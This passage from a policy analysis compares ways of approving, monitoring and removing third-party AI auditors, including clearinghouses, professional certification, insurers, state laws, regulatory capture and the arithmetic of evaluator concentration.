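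Government contracts are the most promising reward. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence, and a government could accept only audits that the clearinghouse had assigned. Developers may also be more willing than they used to be. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as converging on independent verification. But Fathom campaigns for independent verification, and supporting it in general is much easier for a company than letting somebody else choose the verifier.

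The clearinghouse would also be vulnerable to political influence. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. It concludes that private auditors should conduct the audits under government oversight. But a federal clearinghouse would have much the same weakness, because whoever controlled it would decide which auditors get work.

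The memo on EO 14409 proposes a different source of assessors, the research centres that the United States already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres do classified work for the government and can't take money from the developers they would assess. They would run the classified tests, while the National Security Agency would keep the final decision. The memo projects 15 to 30 evaluations a year to begin with, and running costs of $20 million to $50 million a year after the first year. That works out at about $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation. The centres would be independent of developers but not of the Defense Department, which would pay them.

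### Making AI auditing a profession

Doctors and accountants have professional bodies that set exams and can discipline members. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a joint study by the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the Center for Democracy and Technology, examines whether AI assurance could develop in the same way. It is based on interviews with 15 people who audit AI, test models, write standards or train auditors.

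The interviewees agreed that an AI auditor needs technical knowledge, familiarity with the law and experience of managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each an auditor needs and who should accredit auditors. Some also worried that written standards would limit what auditors looked for. Groves and colleagues recommend professional certification, which applies to a person instead of a product. It would have separate tracks, so that an auditor of bank software wouldn't have to learn everything that an auditor of social media needs to know.

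Fifteen interviews can't show that certification would improve audits, and the interviewees warned that it might not. Short and colleagues' study of supply-chain audits suggests that practical training may be more useful than an exam.

Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* concentrates on discipline. Partnership on AI is a non-profit founded by large technology companies, so it has a stake in the matter, but the powers it proposes are quite tough. Overseeing bodies would regularly test members' competence, keep a public register, handle complaints and publish the results of disciplinary cases. They could also expel members. Members would have to carry insurance against claims of bad work once suitable policies exist.

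Its most useful suggestion is that members' contracts might let the overseeing body see clients' information. Without this, a developer's confidentiality clause could prevent a professional body from reading the evidence when it receives a complaint about an AI audit. A developer may refuse such a contract unless every good auditor insists on it.

In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the UK government also preferred to start by certifying professionals, because the standards needed to accredit whole firms were still immature. It planned to set up a group of professional bodies and other organisations to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to create an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Accreditation has moved slowly since then, and UKAS's 2026 guidance on AI added no new requirements.

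This cautious plan answers the complaint about premature standards better than the others do, because an ethics code can be useful before anyone agrees on how to test for dangerous capabilities. But it would be weak against a determined offender, since an expelled AI auditor, unlike a doctor who is struck off, could legally keep working for any developer willing to hire them. Peer review within the profession could also be as lenient as it was among the big audit firms before Enron.

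Certifying people also still lets developers choose their own auditors. In Gujarat, the same certified firms were more honest when the factory hadn't chosen them. Professional certification would probably work best alongside a rule on who assigns the auditor.

### Letting insurers and customers decide

Insurers have a financial reason to care whether an audit is reliable. Suppose an insurer thinks an unaudited AI agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a $2 million claim, and an audited one has a 2% chance. The expected annual cost of claims falls from $100,000 to $40,000, so the insurer can offer the audited customer a discount of up to $60,000. If the auditor was careless and the true chance is still 5%, the insurer loses money on the policy and has reason to stop accepting that auditor's reports.

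The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying to build a business on this idea. It has written a standard that insurers can use to decide whether and how to cover AI systems, and it has a joint offering with the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. Accountants have long experience of checking controls and keeping evidence, and their existing clients could easily buy one more report from them.

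Both partners have commercial interests. AIUC gains if customers come to expect its standard, and the AICPA's members gain if companies pay accountants to do AI audits. An insurer that profits from selling more policies may also want a standard that many customers can pass. Two AIUC employees are among Brundage's co-authors, so the company also has input into the plans for an oversight body.

The threat of claims limits some of this, but only for losses the insurer would have to pay. If a policy covers up to $10 million and an AI agent does $1 billion of damage, the insurer has no financial reason to worry about the other $990 million. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is best suited to the everyday risks of using AI, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, and much less suited to the uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Insurers can learn from hundreds of small claims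 which auditors miss things, but they can't learn much about which auditors would miss the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

Customers could have a similar effect by refusing to buy unaudited models. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* favours an assurance marketplace that rewards rigour and continuous improvement in methods. Most buyers couldn't judge rigour themselves, but a few large ones with their own experts, such as hospital groups or defence ministries, could publish lists of the auditors they accept, which smaller customers could then follow.

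A market for audits can start immediately, without anyone's permission, but it leaves gaps because some developers barely sell to outside customers. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which has put little priority on releasing products. Hospitals and insurers are therefore not in a position to make it hire an auditor.

### Would these designs check the right things?

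The Center for Democracy and Technology has set out eight conditions for outside assessment to work. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

The Brundage plan addresses the first danger best. It would have auditors examine the whole company, including models used only internally, because good behavior by a public model reveals little about a riskier one that customers never see. An insurer has less reason to examine internal models if its policy covers only the public product.

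The plan does less well on the second. It covers misuse, unintended behaviour, security and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, but only for companies that develop frontier AI. An employer that bought a model and used it to reject job applicants unfairly would fall outside it. Professional certification could cover auditors who check employers as well as those who check developers.

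The third danger is greatest where an audit brings legal protection, as it would have under the first version of California's SB 813. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits by unqualified people. The safe harbour they propose for auditors would need care too, since an auditor who can't be sued has one less reason to be thorough. They want it to be narrow enough that the developer and the auditor can't both escape responsibility for the same harm.

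Even a well-qualified auditor can't do much if the audit covers the wrong things. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology says the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Stricter approval of the auditors would have done little to fix that.

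## How the cases compare on admission, monitoring and removal

None of the proposed oversight bodies exists yet, so the best guide to how they might work is the systems that already approve assessors. The table also includes the AI laws that California and Illinois passed in 2026, although nobody has had to use them yet.

| System | Who approves the assessor | Who pays the assessor | What the approving body sees | How removal works, and its use so far |
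|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website certificates | Each browser maker | Mostly the websites | Audits, incident reports and public logs | At once or from a cut-off date; used repeatedly |
| Testing laboratories | Accreditation body, sometimes also a regulator | The laboratory's customers | Documents, visits and proficiency tests | Suspension or revocation; the FCC has withdrawn or denied recognition for 23 laboratories |
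| US auditors of listed companies | PCAOB | The audited company | Working papers from audits the inspectors choose | Fines, bars and revocation; revocation has hit smaller firms |
| Gujarat pollution audits since 2015 | State pollution board | Presumably the factory, at a fixed fee | Audit reports and repeat measurements | The board can strike off an auditor; unclear how often it does |
| EU notified bodies | National authority | The manufacturer or AI provider | Documents, plus joint assessments for medical devices | Restriction, suspension or withdrawal; used for medical devices, no known case for AI |
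| Voluntary AI testing | The developer | The developer, unless the evaluator declines | The evaluator's full report | The developer stops inviting it; outsiders can't tell how often |
| California SB 813 | State agency | Usually the developer | An application and a yearly report, which may leave out results | Suspension or termination; takes effect in 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | State agency, without an examination | The audited company | The auditor's description of itself, and complaints | Removal from the register; starts in 2029 |
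| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The audit report, which officials can also obtain | No known procedure; audits start in 2028 |

Strict admission explains little of the difference between the cases. Gujarat's certified auditors often invented readings, while the PCAOB admits firms easily and relies on later inspections. The cases differ more in what an approving body can find out about an assessor's work, what it could lose by acting against the assessor, and who would take over the work.

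### Can anyone check the assessor's work?

An approving body needs proof to remove an assessor without a long dispute. Browser makers often have proof that anyone can inspect, such as a certificate with a false date. Investors can't read an auditor's working papers, so the PCAOB reads some for them, and investors must trust the PCAOB. People relying on an AI evaluation can usually check very little of it, and the approving body may not be able to check much more.

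An approving body in that position will probably judge evaluators by what it can see. Proving who owns an evaluator is much easier than proving that its tests were poor. The FCC based its decision against the Shenzhen laboratory on ownership alone. If AI approving bodies do the same, they will remove evaluators for conflicts of interest and missing paperwork, but seldom for incompetence.

### Does the approving body need the people it judges?

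Browser makers need very little from any one certificate authority, but most other approving bodies need something from those they approve. The PCAOB hardly needs audit firms' money, but its inspectors may want jobs at those firms. Accreditation bodies will themselves be evaluated by the peers they evaluate. A developer that approves its own evaluator is in the worst position, because it wants a good report from that evaluator.

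This kind of dependence can lead to capture. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. A rule that keeps newcomers out is worth more to a company than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. Stigler therefore expected every industry or occupation with enough political power to seek control over entry. They can often get it because most voters lose too little from any one rule to study it.

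Stigler's evidence was weaker than his claim that industries control their regulators. In the 1930s, American states allowed heavier trucks where railways carried goods over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that states with long rail journeys may have had fewer people, so that heavy trucks endangered fewer of them. Within about a decade of Stigler's article, the United States had also deregulated airlines and trucking, which is hard to explain if those industries controlled their regulators.

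Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think people diagnose capture far too easily. They ask an accuser to do three things:

- say what the public interest requires, in terms that evidence could contradict
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move

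They also distinguish weak capture, where the public still benefits from the regulation, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. They think most capture is probably weak, so the usual remedy is to repair the regulation. Capture can also loosen rules, which they call corrosive capture and consider more common today than the kind Stigler described.

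Their standard is demanding, and they accept that it may miss some real cases, since evidence of intent rarely surfaces when an agency works in secret. But the designers of an approving body can take precautions on much weaker evidence than they would need to accuse anyone.

**State agencies.** The California legislature dropped SB 813's ban on financial dependence. If the public interest requires evaluators who can afford to lose any client, the change moved policy towards developers' interests. Carpenter and Moss would also want evidence that developers sought and secured the change before calling it capture. A shortage of evaluators who could have met the stricter rule explains the change just as well. Even if lobbying caused it, this would probably be weak capture, and legislators could repair the provision and keep the rest of the law.

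Developer funding can weaken an oversight body even if no funder makes a threat, because the staff may know that next year's money is uncertain. Contributions committed five years in advance would help, and so would a rule that no company may provide more than a small share. Industry can also gain influence without funding the body. Carpenter and Moss discuss cultural capture, in which officials who spend their days with an industry come to see problems as people in that industry do. This could happen to an oversight body that recruits mostly from AI companies, even if it has a large endowment.

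Stigler's theory fits professional bodies best, because their members gain when fewer people may join. Stigler found that larger occupations tended to get state licences earlier, though the results weren't robust. California's partial exemption for accountants in AB 1405 looks like another success for a large occupation, but it could also reflect a wish to avoid regulating accountants twice. Before an AI auditing exam becomes compulsory, someone should re-score the work of auditors who passed it and auditors who didn't. If both groups make mistakes equally often, the exam is keeping people out without selecting better auditors.

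**Large customers.** A hospital group that buys AI models wants strict evaluators, so developers would find the group hard to capture. But a cloud company that sells its own models could approve evaluators who are lenient with those models, much as Google could favour its own certificate authority. Rivals could spot this if the company published the evidence for each decision.

Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, list safeguards that have limited capture elsewhere, including open procedures, press attention, court review, experts from outside the industry and splitting power between several regulators. Splitting power could backfire in AI. Moss and Carpenter cite Nolan McCarty's argument that officials who regulate very complex industries may be honest but lack expertise. If so, dividing the few experts among several agencies could make each agency rely more on the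 industry. For example, ten American states with one AI expert each might well be easier to mislead than one agency with ten.

### Who could replace a removed assessor?

Suppose three evaluators do all the outside testing of frontier models, with 50%, 30% and 20% of the work. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares:

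50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800

Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* on mergers, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800. Even a market of five evaluators with equal shares would exceed that threshold, at 2,000.

If the approving body removes the largest evaluator and the other two divide its work in proportion to their size, they end up with 60% and 40%:

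60² + 40² = 5,200

That assumes they can do the work. If neither has spare capacity, half of all testing stops. The next table shows what happens if each remaining evaluator can take on a fifth more work than before.

| Evaluator removed | Index if the others absorb all its work | How much the others would have to grow | Share of all testing left undone if they grow by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
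| Largest (50%) | 5,200 | 100% | 40% |
| Middle (30%) | about 5,900 | 43% | 16% |
| Smallest (20%) | about 5,300 | 25% | 4% |

Removing the largest evaluator does by far the most damage, even though it raises the index least. The index was built to judge competition and doesn't measure spare capacity, which an approving body most needs to know about. The body could ask every evaluator each year how much extra work it could accept at a month's notice, and perhaps pay one or two to keep staff in reserve. This would cost money in years when nothing went wrong, but without it the largest evaluator would be nearly as safe from removal as a Big Four audit firm has been since Arthur Andersen collapsed.

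Overall shares can also hide dependence on a small evaluator. If the smallest evaluator is the only one able to test whether AI models help people make biological weapons, removing it would stop that testing.

### Immediate, dated and partial removal

Immediate removal is right when an assessor's past work may be false, but it also creates the most work of any kind of removal. If the largest evaluator in the example had faked its reports for a year, developers would need to have that year's work repeated as well as get their new models tested. The two remaining evaluators, which together can do 50 units of work a year, would have 150 units to do.

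A cut-off date avoids the repeat work, and setting it some way ahead also gives the other evaluators time to hire. If they could add 10 units of yearly capacity each quarter, they would need five quarters to fully replace the largest evaluator. But an evaluator that the approving body considers unfit would keep testing models during that time.

Restricting an evaluator's scope causes the least disruption. Suppose the largest evaluator is good at everything except biology, which makes up 10 of its 50 units of work. Barring it from biology leaves only those 10 units for others to do. The approving body can do this neatly only if it approved the evaluator field by field, as accreditation bodies and the EU do. Restricting scope is a poor response to fraud, since people who invented biology results may have invented others.

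An approving body should probably have all of these powers. If it can only remove an evaluator completely, it will tend to tolerate mediocre work, because removal is too severe a penalty for anything short of a scandal.

### When a government removes a good evaluator

Officials who can remove bad evaluators can also use that power to silence good ones. For example, a registered auditor in California might report that a chatbot the state uses to advise benefit claimants breaks state law. If officials found a month later that the auditor had left a disclosure out of its registration, they could begin to remove the auditor without mentioning the chatbot, because AB 1405 makes any violation grounds for removal. The auditor would, however, get a chance to correct the mistake.

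Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture unless the industry had caused it, but people who relied on the auditor would still lose it. There is some evidence that politics has its own effect on enforcement. Moss and Carpenter describe a study of American mine safety in which Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees changed how the regulator responded to accidents, beyond the effect of the industry's influence. Keeping companies out of an approving body is therefore not enough to protect it from political influence.

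Narrow grounds for removal, written reasons and a right of appeal to a court would help prevent political removals. Moss and Carpenter note that judges with lifetime tenure are harder to pressure than regulators. However, a court acts only after the decision and only if somebody sues, and a ten-person evaluator with no income may go out of business before the hearing. An evaluator should therefore be able to keep working during the appeal unless there is evidence of fraud. Some bad evaluators would also get extra months of work, but that seems acceptable in exchange for making political removals harder.

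Having several approving bodies also helps protect evaluators from unfair removal. When Chrome, Apple and Mozilla all decided to stop trusting new Entrust certificates, it became hard to argue that one company had a grudge. If a state agency dropped an AI evaluator and hospitals, insurers and other governments kept accepting its reports, people would have good reason to question the agency's motive.

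### Which tests should the government do itself?

An approving body would have fewer difficult decisions if public officials did the most sensitive testing. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared who develops the method, collects the evidence and judges it in nine auditing systems, from aviation to radio devices. Public bodies tend to do more of this work when outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks are uncertain, checking is expensive and the information is sensitive. They also do more when a few companies dominate an industry, since there are fewer audits to do.

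The American aviation regulator is heavily involved at every stage, while private firms do most of the auditing of company accounts. For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need more than ordinary access to a model. Private firms could check a developer's governance and security and run standard benchmarks under a public body's oversight. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of public staff for this if the risks stay high.

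The division is sensible, but the nine cases show only who does the work. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the quality of the audits. Their ratings can also go out of date. For example, they treated radio device testing as an area where information isn't very sensitive and private laboratories can do nearly all the work. The following year, the FCC started excluding Chinese-owned laboratories, partly because these laboratories see secret designs.

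One body doesn't have to do everything. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues consider who should write the tests. The options are a government institute, alone or with hired experts; outside groups funded by grants; or the developer. The authors favour more government involvement where the work needs classified information, but they warn against exaggerating how often it does. A test of whether a model can help troubleshoot a harmless biology experiment also gives some evidence about dangerous uses, and the people who write it need no security clearance. The drawback of splitting the work is that whoever judges the results may need to know a lot about how the test was made. The two papers mostly agree, which is unsurprising because they share several authors.

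Public testing also creates a monopoly. If a new government cut its AI institute's staff or stopped it from publishing, there might be nobody else able to run the most dangerous tests. It would be safer if at least one private evaluator kept up its skills in each field, even if the institute normally did the work.

### Who each entry rule shuts out

Every way of admitting evaluators excludes some who would have done good work. A developer that invites evaluators will overlook people it has never heard of. Accreditation is hard for a group whose tests are new or whose staff can't spare months for paperwork. Registration fees and compulsory insurance are hardest on small non-profits. A cap on income from one client would be difficult for a new firm, because its first client is usually its only one. Security clearance requirements exclude most foreigners. PCAOB registration excludes hardly anybody,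 which is partly why BF Borgers was able to audit hundreds of companies.

Adan and colleagues studied who can evaluate AI independently in Africa. They distinguish control over a test's design from control over the computers, money and model access it needs. In six of their twelve projects, African teams designed the tests and ran the models. Only two of those teams also fully controlled their resources, and Adan and colleagues rated only those two as highly independent. They acknowledge that this link is partly a result of how they define independence.

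SAfriSenti, a South African project on sentiment in local languages, had no external funding and relied on university hardware, some rented computing and volunteers. A team like that can do useful research, but it couldn't pay the $100,000 a year that a place on California's register might cost.

National wealth doesn't fully explain which countries get to run tests. Across the three joint exercises published by the international network of AI safety institutes, Adan and colleagues also found no record of Canada, a wealthy country, running a model. Canada may have preferred to work on translation and analysis, but the documents don't show whether that was the reason.

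These exclusions can make the results worse. In the network's exercise on AI agents, the automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the network, and Kenya's had little say over the scoring. Adan and colleagues can't show that this caused the errors, but the people most likely to notice them had little power to fix them. A user in Nairobi could rely on a favourable report from an approved evaluator that had misread the model's answers.

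Even a well-meant minimum standard can shut evaluators out. Organisations that already had computers and model access did most of the drafting of standards such as AEF-1. Adan and colleagues were able to compare eight African projects with AEF-1. None of the eight documented all of its conditions, and the researchers suspect that few academic evaluations anywhere would. AEF-1 describes a good evaluation reasonably well, but an approving body that used it as an entry test would turn away many universities.

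Approving evaluators for a narrow scope would admit more of them without lowering the standard. An approving body could, for example, approve Kenya's institute to test for fraud in Kiswahili and leave biology to others. The institute would still need a model to test. Adan and colleagues want participants in joint exercises to get direct access to models and computing power on written terms lasting several years, to lead at least one part of the testing, and to be free to publish separately. Wider access to unreleased models increases the risk of leaks, but a fraud test needs only ordinary queries, so the institute could run it on a model already on sale.
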